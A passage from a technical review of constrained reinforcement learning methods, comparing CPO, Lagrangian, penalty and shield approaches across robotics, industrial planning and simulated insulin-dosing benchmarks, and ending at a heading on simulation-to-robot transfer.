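To compensate for these errors, "Constrained Policy Optimization" adds a term to the measured cost in most of its tasks. The term is a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. It is never negative, so a policy that meets the budget on the increased cost also meets it on the original one. It also penalises the agent before a violation, when the original cost is still zero. This generally improved compliance, although it adds another network whose predictions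 can be wrong.

Finally, even an exact update would limit only an average, so single episodes could still exceed the budget.

### Three changes to the update

PCPO, introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), splits each update into two parts. It first takes a TRPO step on reward alone, then projects the result onto the cost limit by choosing the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. Distance can be measured between the network's parameters or between its action probabilities. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, because the projection works from any starting point. In the shortcut example, an agent at p = 0.40 would first move to 0.47 and then drop to 0.25 in the same update. But the projection can carry the policy well outside the trust region. Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as CPO's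 for a policy that starts within its budget, and a looser one for a policy that starts above it. For a step like the one from 0.40, the allowance would be about 2.4 times as large, all else equal. The printed formula for the projection also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted cost, probably by mistake, and code that copied it would underestimate how much an update changes the cost.

First order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) avoids the straight-line approximations and the matrix H. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) shows that if the policy could be any set of probabilities, the best update would multiply each action's old probability by exp((A_r − λA_c)/μ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate that ideal policy. The ideal policy has CPO's worst-case bound if λ and μ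 are exact, but calculating them is impractical for large problems. FOCOPS therefore keeps μ fixed and adjusts λ after each batch by essentially the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian, which makes it a soft method in practice. In the shortcut example with μ = 1 and an agent at p = 0.2, λ must be 3.71 for the ideal policy to be at the limit of p = 0.25. If λ has only reached 3, the ideal policy is at p = 0.40. FOCOPS ignores states where the policy has already changed too much, which may stop the update before p reaches 0.40, but that check does not measure cost.

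Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that CPO tends to swing around the limit because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit has no effect until the policy is close to it. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), changes the shape of the trust region by adding a barrier to the measure of distance between policies, so that a move towards the limit counts as longer than it otherwise would. With a logarithmic barrier of strength β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an agent at p = 0.2 would move only to about 0.207, and later updates would each use about 13 per cent of the remaining budget. The barrier does not change which policy is best, because it affects the length of the steps and not the objective. CPO is the limiting case as β approaches zero. If the agent exceeds its budget, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost is some way below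 the limit, at 80 per cent of the budget in the paper's experiments. The exact version never leaves the budget if it starts inside, but it requires the new policy's true cost. The practical version estimates that cost from the old batch, as CPO does.

### Limiting actions with a probabilistic shield

All these methods apply the constraint only when they update the policy, whereas a shield corrects the agent's actions as it runs. In the shortcut example, a conventional shield would always block the shortcut because its cost of 1 is above the budget of 0.25, and the agent would earn 6 instead of 7.

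Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, propose a shield that corrects the probabilities of actions instead. The agent carries a risk budget, the expected future cost that it may still incur. A network called the backup critic estimates the lowest future cost that the agent could achieve after each action. At every step:

1. The policy proposes a probability for each action and allots it some expected future cost.
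2. The shield raises any allotment that is below the critic's estimate for that action.
3. If the average allotment fits within the risk budget, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the shield moves probability to the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, until the average fits.
4. If even the backup action does not fit, the shield chooses it anyway.

Suppose the policy proposes the shortcut with probability 0.6, and the critic correctly estimates a cost of 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the long route. The average allotment is then 0.6, which exceeds the risk budget of 0.25. Ignoring discounting, the shield replaces the proposal with the long route 58 per cent of the time, which reduces the probability of the shortcut to 0.25. The policy keeps the reward of 7 that it would have lost under a conventional shield.

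In a longer task, ProSh changes the risk budget according to the state the agent reaches. If chance takes the agent somewhere more dangerous than expected, the budget rises, because the old one might be impossible to meet. The budget is smaller after better outcomes, so the average stays the same. ProSh therefore limits only expected cost, as CPO does.

The guarantee applies to every policy that passes through the shield, including one that has just had a bad update. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, the expected discounted cost is at most the starting risk budget plus

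2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The starting budget must also be large enough for the critic to consider it achievable. With γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the possible excess is 20, and reducing it to 1 would require a critic with no error above 0.005. The constants differ somewhat between the paper's theorems, but in all of them the excess depends on the critic's worst error. Policy updates of any size leave it unchanged.

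Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, although the shield could also work with PPO. They used six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. Costs stayed within the limit throughout training on the two speed tasks, and after a short initial period on the two circle tasks. Results on the two goal tasks were less clear, because average costs were mostly within the limit but part of the spread between runs was above it. ProSh also earned less reward on the goal tasks than CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit.

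The guarantee depends on the backup critic being accurate everywhere, including in states the agent has rarely visited. To give the critic relevant experience, ProSh lets the backup policy take over partway through some training episodes. The paper cites results showing that the critic's error shrinks to zero under certain conditions. For a small problem with a table of values, sufficient exploration is enough. A neural network must be very large, fit its training targets perfectly and stay close to its initial parameters. A critic early in training meets neither set of conditions. As future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy. Their proof that the shield preserves the best reward covers only deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result. Even an accurate critic's estimates may be wrong if the environment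 changes after training.

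## Which method works best when conditions stay the same?

The worst-case bounds for CPO and for the hinge penalty are too loose to predict how a trained agent will behave, so choosing a method requires experiments. Most researchers test an agent in the environment where it trained, or in new layouts from the same generator. This is the easiest test of a cost limit because the agent faces the kind of conditions it trained on, so a failure cannot be blamed on a change in conditions.

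### Safety Gym: CPO against learned multipliers

Ray and colleagues published an early large comparison in 2019, together with Safety Gym. They used three simulated robots: a point that can turn and move forwards or backwards, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot had three tasks, which were reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each task had an easier level with some unsafe objects and areas and a harder one with many more, which made 18 environments. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

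Every constrained method had a cost limit of 25 per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so on average up to 2.5 per cent of an agent's steps could be unsafe. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

Ray and colleagues recorded three measures:

- **Return:** the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
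- **Violation:** the amount by which the average cost per episode exceeds the budget at the end of training.
- **Cost rate:** the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps.

They divided each measure by the result for unconstrained PPO, then averaged over all 18 environments:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
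| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 225 in an environment, a violation score of 0.59 would mean a cost of about 143, and a score of 0.03 would mean a cost of about 31. The method that constrains every update therefore exceeded the budget by far more than the methods with a learned penalty.

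CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are the fairest pair to compare, because both build on TRPO. CPO's return was more than twice as high, but its violation was about 30 times as large. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its limit below any that keeps to it, regardless of reward, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods did better.

Complying with the cost budget greatly reduced these methods' reward. PPO-Lagrangian lost about three quarters of PPO's return on average, and its normalised return on Doggo was 0.0. It stayed close to the budget there but didn't learn the tasks. CPO's normalised return on Doggo was 0.55, but its violation score was 1.07, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO, though better than unconstrained TRPO's 1.51.

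Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their results contradict the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. They attribute the difference to approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks. Their version of CPO also left out the learned estimate of future danger that had generally improved its compliance in the 2017 paper. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each can do.

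### Two later benchmarks

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared safe learning methods on a wider range of robots, including drones, robot arms and a humanoid. Every method was built on TRPO and used the same network size and training procedure, so differences in the underlying algorithm could not affect the ranking. The results resemble those from Safety Gym. Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs overall and usually balanced cost and reward, but agents trained with them struggled to earn reward on robot arms. CPO and its variant PCPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained TRPO but incurred higher costs than the Lagrangian methods, especially on complex robots.

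GUARD set the target cost to zero. With that target, a standard Lagrange multiplier can never fall, so the penalty on cost keeps growing for as long as the agent incurs any, which favours low cost over reward. None of the end-to-end methods reliably reached zero cost.

A zero budget is an even bigger problem for IPO, the logarithmic barrier method, because the barrier is undefined for any policy over budget, which here means any policy with a cost. Zhao and colleagues group IPO with the Lagrangian methods and rank it last among them, but its poor result in GUARD is little evidence of how a barrier performs with a budget above zero.

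*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison from robots to industrial planning. An agent might schedule compressor maintenance, manage stock across a supply chain or decide which power generators to run. Most of its environments are deterministic, so an optimisation solver can find the best possible reward for comparison. The main results cover eight environments, each with a cost budget of 25.

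| Method | Met the budget | On the reward–violation frontier | Best overall trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each number is a count of environments. A method is on the frontier if no other method achieved both a higher reward and a lower violation. Ramanujam and colleagues scored the frontier methods under 101 weightings of reward against violation and chose the one that came first most often as the best trade-off.

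TRPO-Lagrangian did best again, but CPO met the budget almost as often, which it had not done in Safety Gym. A method solved an environment to "reasonable optimality" if its reward was within 35 per cent of the solver's optimum and its violation was below 25. P3O did not solve any environment to this standard, and no method solved the blending problem or the two production-scheduling problems. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty to decisions such as assigning tasks to machines, where a tiny change in an action can break a constraint.

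The benchmark also shows that judging agents by their training curves is risky, because the cost at the end of training may not be the cost of the finished agent. In four of the eight environments, P3O's average cost in the final training epoch differed by more than 100, and by more than 30 per cent, from its cost in ten evaluation episodes in the same environment. FOCOPS had the same problem in three environments.

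### P3O's own results

P3O adds a hinge penalty to PPO's loss. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two tasks with a single cost limit. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe area narrower than the circle. In PointGather, a point robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives means with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and its last column shows how much more reward P3O earned than each alternative.

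| Task and budget | Method | Reward | Cost | P3O's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle, 50 | P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | – |
| | CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 18% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 34% |
| | FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 9% |
| PointGather, 0.5 | P3O | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | – |
| | CPO | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 47% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 31% |
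| | FOCOPS | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 46% |

The gains are P3O's extra reward divided by the other method's reward. The paper's text gives different percentages, which understate most of the gains in its table: 15%, 24% and 9% for AntCircle, and 34%, 23% and 31% for PointGather, in the same order of methods. Zhang and colleagues probably divided the extra reward by P3O's own reward instead, which gives results within about two percentage points of all these figures.

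On AntCircle, PPO-Lagrangian used only 55 per cent of its budget. Some of P3O's extra reward may come from running closer to the limit, and a better-tuned multiplier might have had the same effect. PointGather is a cleaner comparison, because the two methods had nearly equal costs and their confidence intervals for reward do not overlap. But the reward in PointGather already includes a penalty of 1 for each bomb, so reward and cost conflict less than they do in many tasks.

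Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that P3O's cost converges close to the limit. This allows more reward but leaves little room for variation between runs. If they calculated the confidence intervals in the usual way, P3O's cost on AntCircle had a standard deviation of about 8.5 between runs. Assuming a normal distribution, roughly one run in three would end above the limit of 50, even though the mean is 46.2. For PPO-Lagrangian, the same calculation gives fewer than one run in a hundred. This difference matters to a designer who trains and deploys a single agent.

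### Where PPO-Lagrangian overtakes P3O

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) included P3O and PPO-Lagrangian among the baselines in *e-COP*. They developed neither of these methods, so they had less reason to favour one over the other. Their own method, also called e-COP, is for tasks with a fixed episode length and combines learned multipliers with a quadratic penalty. They ran each method five times per task, with 500 episodes of 200 steps in each run. The table gives means, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for reward.

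| Task and cost limit | P3O: reward | P3O: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 20 | 1669.4 ± 13.7 | 20.1 | 1431.2 ± 25.2 | 18.8 |
| PointCircle, 10 | 89.1 ± 7.1 | 9.9 | 57.2 ± 9.2 | 9.8 |
| AntCircle, 10 | 182.6 ± 18.7 | 9.8 | 134.4 ± 10.3 | 9.6 |
| PointReach, 25 | 76.3 ± 6.4 | 26.3 | 46.1 ± 14.8 | 25.1 |
| AntReach, 25 | 73.6 ± 5.1 | 24.8 | 54.2 ± 9.5 | 21.9 |
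| Grid, 75 | 201.5 ± 39.2 | 79.3 | 276.3 ± 57.9 | 71.8 |
| Bottleneck, 50 | 291.1 ± 26.7 | 45.3 | 298.3 ± 71.2 | 41.4 |
| Navigation, 10 and 25 | 153.5 ± 25.2 | 9.9 and 24.5 | 175.1 ± 3.7 | 9.9 and 22.3 |

P3O earned more reward on the first five tasks, and the confidence intervals do not overlap on any of them. On AntCircle, P3O earned 36 per cent more than PPO-Lagrangian, close to the 34 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' results. PPO-Lagrangian used 96 per cent of its budget this time, so unused budget cannot explain most of the gap. The two studies used different budgets and episode lengths, but P3O did better on this kind of task in both.

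The order reverses on the last three tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than P3O. The difference was 37 per cent on Grid, 14 per cent on Navigation, which has two cost limits, and only 2 per cent on Bottleneck. On Grid, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was also below the limit of 75, while P3O's was above it. The confidence intervals for reward overlap on all three tasks, so these results do not establish that PPO-Lagrangian is better there, but they do count against any claim that P3O is better in general.

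P3O's mean cost also exceeded the limit more often, on three tasks to PPO-Lagrangian's one, though some of these excesses were tiny, such as 20.1 against a limit of 20. IPO kept its mean cost within the limit on all eight tasks, in contrast to its poor result in GUARD. But it earned less reward than P3O on six of them, as one would expect from a barrier that penalizes the policy before its cost reaches the limit.

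OmniSafe's *Case Study* also reverses the usual reward ranking. The library's developers trained P3O and PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks for 10 million steps with five seeds. They describe P3O as earning slightly less reward but having a steadier cost, with fewer episodes over the limit. They support this with charts but give no numerical results.

Zhang and colleagues call PPO-Lagrangian too conservative, while OmniSafe calls P3O conservative and PPO-Lagrangian "radical", meaning that it pursues reward at the expense of safety. Both agree that PPO-Lagrangian's cost fluctuates more than P3O's.

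### Why the rankings disagree

PPO-Lagrangian can stay well within its cost limit or exceed it, depending on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Zhang and colleagues list a starting value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, with no separate values for tasks whose budgets ranged from 0.5 to 50. Spoor and colleagues started their multiplier at 0.001. If a study uses only one configuration of each method, its results reflect those settings as much as the methods themselves. The same applies to P3O and its penalty weight κ.

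A second experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues shows how much settings can matter. They ran e-COP with four settings of its quadratic penalty on two tasks and compared the results with P3O. All the mean costs were within or very close to the limit of 20. On PointCircle, e-COP's reward ranged from 145.2 to 168.6, while P3O earned 162.4. On AntReach, e-COP's reward ranged from 48.2 to 65.2, while P3O earned 61.1. e-COP earned more than P3O in only three of the eight comparisons. With different settings, Agnihotri and colleagues could have reported that their new method earned less than P3O on both tasks.

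The papers on P3O, e-COP and C3PO each report that their own method performs best overall, but researchers usually spend more effort tuning the method they propose. In Agnihotri and colleagues' main table, on five of eight tasks, e-COP earned the most reward among the methods whose mean cost was within the limit. They did tune the baselines to some extent, choosing the discount factor that worked best for each.

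Milosevic and colleagues compared C3PO, which uses a hinge that moves as the agent approaches its cost limit, with six other methods, including P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They report that C3PO performed better and controlled cost more tightly, but it exceeded its limit on two of eight tasks. Its penalty weight also increased on a schedule during training. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison, with equal tuning for every method, to show how much of the improvement comes from the moving hinge.

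The comparison also depends on what is measured. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, where the agent must stay within its limit throughout training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must do so. P3O's and e-COP's tables mainly address safe convergence. OmniSafe's charts cover all training episodes, so they include any reward an agent earned while over its limit. PPO-Lagrangian could therefore earn more reward than P3O in those charts without producing a better final policy.

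Averages over a training run can also hide swings like those of the learned multiplier in the shortcut example. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although it is clearly worse. OmniSafe's charts show the spread of costs but leave out data points beyond three standard deviations, which could remove some of the rare, high-cost episodes that matter most for safety.

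### Where independent comparisons agree

The most consistent finding is that CPO often exceeds its cost limit despite constraining every update. It exceeded the limit on average in Safety Gym, and on both of Zhang and colleagues' single-limit tasks. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, its mean cost was over the limit on four of seven tasks. On three of those four (PointReach, AntReach and Bottleneck), CPO also earned the most reward of any method. On AntReach it earned 102.3, compared with 73.6 for P3O, but its mean cost was 35.1 against a limit of 25. CPO's high rewards therefore have to be weighed against its costs. The main exception is SafeOR-Gym, where only TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget in more environments than CPO.

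Learned multipliers usually bring the average final cost close to the budget or below it, according to Safety Gym, Zhang and colleagues, and Agnihotri and colleagues. GUARD set a target of zero and found the lowest costs with Lagrangian methods. The benchmarks support multipliers more strongly with TRPO than with PPO, because neither GUARD nor SafeOR-Gym tested PPO-Lagrangian. Safety Gym tested both versions, and the TRPO version earned more reward with slightly less violation.

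The evidence for P3O is thinner. Zhang and colleagues and OmniSafe found that P3O's cost was steadier than PPO-Lagrangian's during training, but only OmniSafe's result is independent of P3O's developers. P3O earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both of Zhang and colleagues' tasks and on five of Agnihotri and colleagues' eight, while OmniSafe found that PPO-Lagrangian earned more. These results do not support a general ranking of the two methods by reward.

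Several of the comparisons also share code, so a weakness in one implementation could affect more than one result. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on Ray and colleagues' code, GUARD builds partly on Safety Gym, and SafeOR-Gym uses OmniSafe's implementations. Most of the robot tasks also come from the same small family of simulated circles, goals and hazards. On SafeOR-Gym's industrial planning tasks, P3O lost the advantage it had shown in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and CPO stayed within its budget about as often as the best method.

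## Do these agents stay safe when conditions change?

An agent that meets its cost budget in training can exceed it later, because the expected cost J_C depends on both the policy and the environment, and either can change. Suppose the agent in the shortcut example has learned the best permitted policy, which takes the shortcut a quarter of the time at an expected cost of 0.25. If the shortcut becomes more dangerous and its cost doubles to 2, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.5. A Lagrange multiplier, a hinge penalty and CPO's condition on updates act only during training, so they cannot correct this.

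A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent is trained and those in which it is used. The shift can change how the environment responds to the agent's actions, what the agent observes, or both, as can happen when a robot trained in simulation is used in the real world.

### Insulin advice for unfamiliar patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests eight safe learning methods on simulated patients with diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent recommends an amount of carbohydrate to eat and a dose of insulin to take, either of which can be zero. It receives 14 measurements, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time until the next planned meal. It doesn't receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate, which vary from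 person to person.

The cost rises as glucose leaves the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. It rises faster on the low side because low glucose is more immediately dangerous. Under the printed formula, a steady reading 10 mg/dL below the range has 7.5 times the cost of one 10 mg/dL above it. The reward is mainly the fall in predicted cost over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. Smaller terms discourage unnecessary meals and doses. The cost budget was 100 per episode.

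The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each of these, Kwon and colleagues trained one policy for children, one for adolescents and one for adults, making nine policies per method. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, in one-day episodes, then tested it without retraining for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in its group. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

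Earlier sections covered six of the eight methods. The other two are CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and CUP, which projects each update back towards the limit. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose was in the healthy range and a clinical risk index. The index is 0 at a glucose level of about 112, roughly 8 at either end of the healthy range, and about 22 at both 50 and 250.

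| Method | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: unseen patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
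| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues use a standard of more than 80 per cent time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven methods met it on the training patient, but none did on the unseen patients. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the unseen patients spent about 2.4 more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patient did. PCPO, the projection-based version of CPO, performed badly throughout, so its small improvement on unseen patients is not useful evidence about transfer.

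The other seven methods finished between 74 and 78 per cent, and most of the differences between them were smaller than the variation between seeds. It made little difference whether a method used a learned multiplier or a condition on each update.

Most of the failures were low-glucose events, which are more dangerous than high-glucose ones. In type 1 patients, PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 13.3 per cent for low glucose and 2.0 per cent for high glucose. In type 2 patients without a pump, the rates were 17.4 and 0.3 per cent.

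### One training patient and no unconstrained agent

Training on a single patient makes this a severe test. Safety Gym agents see a new layout every episode, but an agent trained on one patient is never rewarded for learning what would work in another. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. But a designer with this simulator could train on many virtual patients, and the study does not show how much of the drop would then remain.

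The drop in scores probably comes from the change of patient, not from the longer test. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven, but according to an appendix, the scores on the training patient also come from seven-day episodes.

The size of the drop is less certain. Later tables comparing agents with and without a shield imply that, without one, PPO-Lagrangian averaged about 78 per cent on unseen patients instead of 75, and CPO averaged 79 instead of 77. The two methods would then have lost 7 or 8 percentage points instead of 10.

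The study also measures clinical outcomes but does not report how far agents exceeded their cost budget on unseen patients. An agent could stay within its budget and still fail the clinical standard. If the simulator adds the cost once per five-minute step, a patient whose glucose stayed at 65 mg/dL all day would have a total cost of about 76, which is within the budget of 100, but would spend no time in the healthy range. The budget would also need rescaling for a seven-day test, because the same behaviour would incur about seven times the cost.

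Reward and cost also conflict less here than in the shortcut example, since both favour healthy glucose, so the agents' failure on new patients is weak evidence that reward outweighs a safety limit. It looks more like a loss of skill, because advice that suits one patient can lead to too much insulin for another.

The main table doesn't include a fixed penalty, P3O or unconstrained PPO, which are the comparisons that matter most for soft constraints, so it cannot show whether learning with a cost limit made the drop larger or smaller. RCPO is the closest to a fixed penalty because it subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, but it learns the weight. The study's version of RCPO also appears to use trust-region updates instead of PPO, since its settings include the matrix calculation that TRPO needs and no clipping range.

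### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next two hours. The network produces several possible trajectories and combines them using weights fitted to the patient's recent history, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining.

What the shield does depends on the current glucose reading:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours eating 15 g of carbohydrate and discourages any insulin dose.
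2. From 60 to 80, it makes no forecasts and mostly leaves the decision to the policy. In this range, small errors in the forecast had led to repeated and unnecessary corrections.
3. At 80 or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs them with every possible meal size and forecasts the result of each pair. It discourages any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.

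The shield discourages an action by adding a negative number to the logarithm of its probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The number is −5, −10 or −15, chosen separately for each method using validation data. Adding −5 divides the action's probability relative to the others by about 148.

This makes the shield soft. Suppose it flags the route in the shortcut example as unsafe and applies an adjustment of −5. This reduces a 25 per cent chance of taking the shortcut to about 0.2 per cent, but reduces a 99.9 per cent chance only to 87 per cent, because the adjustment is too small to offset such a high initial probability. An adjustment of −15 would reduce the 99.9 per cent chance to 0.03 per cent.

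The table shows how the shield changed the results on unseen patients, in percentage points. Glucose variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and lower values are better.

| Method | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: variability | Type 2 with pump: time in range | Type 2 with pump: variability | Type 2 without pump: time in range | Type 2 without pump: variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
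| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | −3.2 | +14.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7 | −2.6 | +13.5 | −6.7 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | −3.9 | +12.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +5.5 |

With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO improved most in type 2 patients with pumps, where time in range rose to 93.0 and 95.1 per cent respectively. Averaged over the three forms of diabetes, both methods reached about 87 per cent with the shield, close to their scores on the training patient.

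In type 2 patients without pumps, the three methods with learned multipliers gained less time in range, and glucose became more variable. Kwon and colleagues attribute the extra variability to emergency meals, which raise glucose sharply, and see it as a trade-off for avoiding severe low glucose. The event rates for PPO-Lagrangian fit this explanation, with low-glucose events falling from 17.4 to 9.4 per cent and high-glucose events rising from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent.

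### Limits of the forecast shield

The shield adjusts the probabilities that the policy outputs, so it can do little to improve a poor policy. Even with the shield, PCPO kept patients in the healthy range only 35 to 45 per cent of the time.

The theoretical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The shield's lower threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 with some probability, say 95 per cent, any action the shield does not flag keeps glucose at or above 70 over the forecast period with at least that probability. The guarantee does not cover flagged actions, which the agent can still choose because the shield is soft.

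For some patient groups, the margin of 10 mg/dL is smaller than the typical forecast error, so the guarantee offers little assurance, and the evidence that the shield helps them comes only from the experiments. The main accuracy result is a root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL over two hours. On an unseen test set reported in an appendix, however, the average absolute error was between 8 and 13 mg/dL for adults and about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes. Adapting the forecast to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10 per cent.

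In a separate stress test, Kwon and colleagues let patients ignore some of the advice. With full compliance, the shield added an average of 5.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.5 for CPO across all three forms of diabetes. These gains were noticeably smaller than the averages of 8.9 and 7.8 implied by the main tables, even though the stress test reports the best of four adjustment sizes for each method. When patients followed only half the advice, the gains were still 5.0 and 3.6 points. The shield therefore does not depend on perfect compliance, but its usual benefit may be closer to 5 points than to 14.

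A stricter shield based on fixed rules did worse for most methods. It forces the patient to eat and blocks all insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and it also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. In type 1 patients, this shield cut PPO-Lagrangian's low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent and time in range fell from 78.7 to 73.2 per cent. Strictly enforcing a simple rule can therefore reduce one danger while increasing another. This does not show that soft shields are better than hard ones in general, because the rule-based shield also lacks forecasts.

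Forecasting also slows the agent down. A test run with PPO-Lagrangian took about 11 seconds without a shield, 32 with fixed rules and 434 with forecasts. That speed may be acceptable for advice every five minutes, but a robot that acts 100 times a second would need a much faster method.

### When the agent's observations are wrong

An agent can also exceed its cost limit in a familiar environment if its sensor readings are wrong. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies small errors in what the agent observes. These errors don't change the true state, the reward or the cost function, but they cause the policy to choose its action for a slightly different state.

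Their argument starts from what they call tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best policy within the budget and so must exceed the budget. In the shortcut example, the best policy within the budget earns 7, and every policy that earns more takes the shortcut more than a quarter of the time.

If tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy uses its whole cost budget, so any error that raises its cost puts it over the limit. An agent with budget left could earn more by following a tempting policy in a small share of episodes, without exceeding the limit. This argument assumes the agent can mix policies, which Liu and colleagues allow by giving it an extra choice between two modes.

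They use this to design two attacks, each of which may change every observation by at most a distance ε:

- **Maximum cost:** choose the false observation for which the policy's action has the highest predicted cost.
- **Maximum reward:** choose the false observation for which the policy's action has the highest predicted reward.

The second attack pursues the same goal as ordinary training, but if it raises the reward of the best permitted policy at all, the resulting behaviour must be tempting and so must exceed the budget. It is hard to notice, because an operator who monitors only the reward would see the agent improve. Liu and colleagues report that this attack was strong in practice as well as in theory, while attacks designed to reduce reward did not always make agents unsafe.

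The proof applies to the best permitted policy, which training seldom finds exactly. An agent that takes the shortcut only 15 per cent of the time could earn more within its budget, so an attack could raise its reward without causing a violation. An attacker also needs to know the policy and predict reward or cost well. These attacks show the worst that errors of a given size can do. Ordinary sensor noise is not chosen to do harm, so it should typically do less.

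Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let q be the largest change in the action probabilities that an error of size ε can cause in any state. If each step costs at most 1, a policy that normally stays within the budget d has a cost under attack of at most

d + 2q · ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γq/(1 − γ)² ) · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

where p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. With γ = 0.99, p = 1 and q = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most about 2. With q = 0.01, the formula allows nearly 1,000, although no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100. As with CPO's guarantee, the bound is informative only for very small changes. Liu and colleagues call it tight, but their reason is only that the extra cost disappears when there is no error or when the policy ignores its observations.

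A policy that changes its action sharply when its observations change slightly has a large q in the formula, so the same sensor error can do more harm. The result concerns the policy itself, so it applies equally to agents trained with a hinge penalty, a multiplier or CPO.

### From simulation to a walking robot

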